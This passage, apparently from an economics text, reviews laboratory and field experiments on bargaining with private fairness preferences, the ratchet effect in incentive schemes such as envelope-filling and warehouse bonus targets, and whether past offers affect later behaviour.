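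Fanning and Kloosterman suspect that fairness concerns distorted many of these results. People often reject an offer that leaves them with much less than the other side, even though refusing costs them money, and others can't observe how strongly they feel about this. In the running example, a price of 1 gives the high type a gain of 2 and the seller only 1. A seller who resents this may refuse to cut her price that far, and a seller who cares only about money may profit by imitating her. High prices could then be part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and the experimenters would have been wrong to assume that participants care only about money.

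### Fairness as the private type

Fanning and Kloosterman therefore designed an experiment in which preferences about fairness were the only private information. They recruited 236 students at the University of Virginia. A proposer offered a responder some of 100 chips. If the responder refused, the chips lost 5 per cent of their value and the proposer made another offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. In other sessions, the game ended after a single offer. A chip was worth either the same to both players or three times as much to the proposer. In the second case, the responder needed 75 chips for an equal share of the money. Participants usually played ten matches, each with a new partner. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below cover the last five matches.

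A responder who insists on an equal share corresponds to the low-value buyer. Each refusal should make the proposer think it more likely that she faces such a responder, so she should raise her offer. A responder who cares only about money will wait for the higher offer, so a patient proposer should offer almost an equal share at once.

With a single offer, waiting is impossible. A proposer who thinks that the responder either insists on equality or accepts anything should then offer an equal share only if the probability of the first is above 1/2, or above 3/4 when chips are worth more to her. The repeated and single-offer games are thus more likely to differ when chips are worth more to her, and they did:

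| Chips worth three times as much to the proposer | Repeated offers | Single offer |
|---|---|---|
| First offer, in chips | 69.7 | 55.3 |
| Lowest first offer the responder would accept, in chips | 71.6 | 36.1 |
| Proposer's payoff | 72.0 | 99.8 |
| Responder's payoff | 70.7 | 46.6 |

The second row is strong evidence that responders looked ahead. They demanded twice as much when they could expect another offer, so a dislike of unequal shares cannot fully explain their behavior. When chips were worth the same to both players, first offers were about the same in both games, but the lowest acceptable offer was 46.2 chips with repeated offers and 27.8 with a single offer.

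The model also predicts the size of the first offer well. With equally valuable chips, a fifth of responders in the single-offer game demanded at least 50. If a fifth of responders insist on equality and the rest want only money, the equilibrium offers are 45.1, 47.5 and 50 in successive rounds. The average first offer with repeated offers was 46.0. This match is partly luck, because the model assumes that the other four fifths would accept any single offer, when in fact they demanded about 22 chips on average.

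The experiment also provides less direct evidence on belief updating. After a refusal, proposers raised their offers on average from 41.8 to 46.4 chips when chips were equally valuable, and from 64.1 to 69.4 when they were not. The offers alone cannot show whether proposers had become more convinced that the responder insisted on equality or were simply trying a higher number after every refusal.

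The predicted outcome took time to appear. When chips were worth more to proposers, proposers offered an average of 46.6 in their first match and 70.9 in their last. With equally valuable chips and repeated offers, 57 per cent of responders demanded at least 50, although the theory predicts that someone who wanted only money would accept anything above 47.5. Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that these responders followed a rule of thumb instead of calculating the cost of delay. The published version, *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (2022), also concludes that behaviour closely matched the theory.

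### Hiding productivity in the laboratory

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, tested the ratchet effect in a game between firms and planners. The participants were Chinese students and Chinese managers who had faced this situation at work. A firm that produced a lot in the first period risked a tougher target in the second, so productive firms were expected to produce no more than unproductive ones.

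Participants moved towards the pooling equilibrium only gradually and never fully reached it. Raising the stakes fivefold made them behave more strategically from the start. Describing the roles as those of planners and managers had the same effect, but mainly on participants who were managers in real life. The wording did not change what anyone could earn, so it probably helped the managers recognise a familiar problem.

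The ratchet effect also depends on how the principal behaves. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, discuss a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri in which most agents revealed how productive they were. Principals seldom responded by raising their quotas, so the agents lost little by being open. The ratchet effect was absent because principals did not exploit what they had learnt, so its absence does not show that the agents lacked foresight.

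Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested whether competition reduces the ratchet effect. In their experiment, a worker chose high or low output, and the firm then charged him a high or low fee for his job. Many productive workers chose low output to avoid the higher fee. Cardella and Depew report that this effect almost disappeared when there was competition among firms or workers.

In these games, participants chose an output level from a list. Cardella and Depew instead had students at Texas Tech University do real work, filling envelopes for the alumni association in two ten-minute periods. They paid 20 cents per envelope in the first period. In the second, one group received the same rate, while the rate for the other groups fell to 10 cents if first-period output was too high. Cardella and Depew announced this rule in advance.

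| When the second-period rate was cut | Workers | Average output, first period | Workers who filled 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| If the worker filled more than 29 | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| If at least four in a group of seven did | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The same group rule, after a three-minute discussion | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

Workers who kept the 20-cent rate throughout filled an average of 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second. Under the individual rule, a worker with the same output would earn $11.39, but he could earn $14.74 if he stopped at 29 in the first period and still filled 44.7 in the second. Most workers held back, although 13 of the 45 exceeded the limit.

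Under the group rule, each worker could hope that enough of the others would hold back, and output was close to normal. When the workers could talk privately beforehand, they resumed much of their restraint, even though nobody could see whether the others kept to the agreement. Setting one rate for a whole group may therefore weaken the ratchet effect, but less so if the workers can coordinate.

Cardella and Depew fixed the rate cut in advance, so no principal had to learn anything or decide whether to cut the rate. Their experiment therefore tests only workers' foresight. Workers who held back in the first period were less productive in the second, probably because they had practiced less. The standard models leave out this effect.

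Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Cardella and Depew cite a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher rate later. They also cite Macartney's finding that pupils' results fell in a pattern consistent with teachers holding back to avoid higher targets. Allen and Lueck, however, found little sign of the ratchet effect in farm contracts. These data are hard to interpret because researchers rarely know how much people could have produced.

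### A warehouse where almost nobody slowed down

Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, studied workers who collected customers' orders in a large warehouse. The firm paid them a bonus based on their speed relative to a target. When it introduced this bonus with fixed targets, output rose by about 12.5 per cent, so the workers responded to money.

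In the main trial, Abeler and colleagues randomly divided 1,294 new workers into two groups. For 631 of them, the target in weeks 7 to 9 would be the average of their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the speed of experienced workers. A worker of typical speed who worked 10 per cent faster in weeks 4 to 6 would face a target about 5 per cent higher. The other workers knew that their targets in weeks 7 to 9 would not depend on their own speed.

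The first group worked only 0.1 per cent more slowly than the second in weeks 4 to 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Abeler and colleagues estimated from the workers' response to the original bonus that workers who fully understood the rule would have slowed down by at least 5.5 per cent. In a second trial, with 1,447 workers over ten months, one group's average speed determined everyone's targets for the following month. That group slowed down by about 1 per cent, and the slowdown did not grow significantly with experience.

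The workers might have understood the rule but kept working fast for other reasons, such as fear of dismissal or loyalty to the firm. The theory would then be wrong only about their preferences. To check this, Abeler and colleagues ran an online experiment with 430 of the warehouse workers, who earned money by clicking a button as often as they could in 90-second periods. The workers knew that outside researchers were running the experiment and that the firm would not see their answers.

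Some of these workers faced a rule like the one in the warehouse. Others faced a simpler rule that subtracted their earnings in one period from those in the next. Both rules gave workers a reason to slow down in the first and third periods.

| Rule | Average clicks when it paid to slow down | Prediction for fully rational workers | Workers who mentioned a reason to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the warehouse | 440 | at most 397 | 19% |
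| Simple | 337 | 347 | 44% |

Workers came much closer to the prediction under the simple rule. Loyalty and fear of dismissal cannot explain the difference, because workers were assigned to the rules at random. In the warehouse-like version, they failed to notice how their effort would affect their later pay. This failure of sequential rationality persisted even though many of them had spent months under a similar rule at work.

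Abeler and colleagues gave the workers three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Those who solved at least two slowed down even under the complicated rule, while those who solved fewer hardly did. Workers who responded strategically online also slowed down more in the warehouse. A model with both naive and sophisticated agents, such as Patel and colleagues' model of repeated sales, therefore seems more realistic here than one in which everyone looks ahead.

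Further experiments with workers recruited on an online platform showed that three features of the rule made its effect harder to see: it included some random variation, changed the reward for later effort instead of deducting a sum from later pay, and described the consequences in terms of targets instead of money. Cardella and Depew's students had an easier problem because they knew exactly how many envelopes would halve their rate.

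Missing the incentive did not necessarily hurt the workers as a group. Abeler and colleagues estimate that the firm's profit and the total surplus were higher than if everyone had understood it. Workers who understood it would have slowed down, and the firm might have responded by setting targets so high that nobody earned a bonus.

In both the warehouse and the envelope experiment, people knew the rule in advance. An agent in the theoretical models has a harder task because he must work out for himself what the principal will want to do with the information. Evidence that people overlook announced consequences is therefore a reason to doubt that agents would always foresee the principal's response.

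### Do past offers matter?

None of these experiments tests stationarity directly. The closest evidence comes from Fanning and Kloosterman, who asked responders in every round for the lowest offer they would accept. If a responder's strategy is stationary, this minimum should not change after they refuse an offer.

| After a first-round refusal | Equally valuable chips | Chips worth more to the proposer |
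|---|---|---|
| Responders who kept the same minimum | 53% | 70% |
| Average fall in the responder's minimum | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Average rise in the proposer's offer | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Most of the movement came from the proposer, as the theory predicts. But many responders changed their minimum, and those who reached a second round may have been unusually stubborn. The experiment also gave players little opportunity to change the outcome by basing their choices on earlier play. As in the gap case of the durable-good model, the game has essentially one equilibrium path, so there is no second equilibrium in which a reputation for low offers would help the proposer.

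The high prices in Rapoport, Erev and Zwick's experiment could reflect a history-dependent equilibrium like Ausubel and Deneckere's, in which buyers expect a price cut to destroy the seller's reputation, or the participants may not have found any equilibrium. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could vary past prices at random, without revealing anything new about the buyer's value, and see whether the buyer responds differently to the same current offer.
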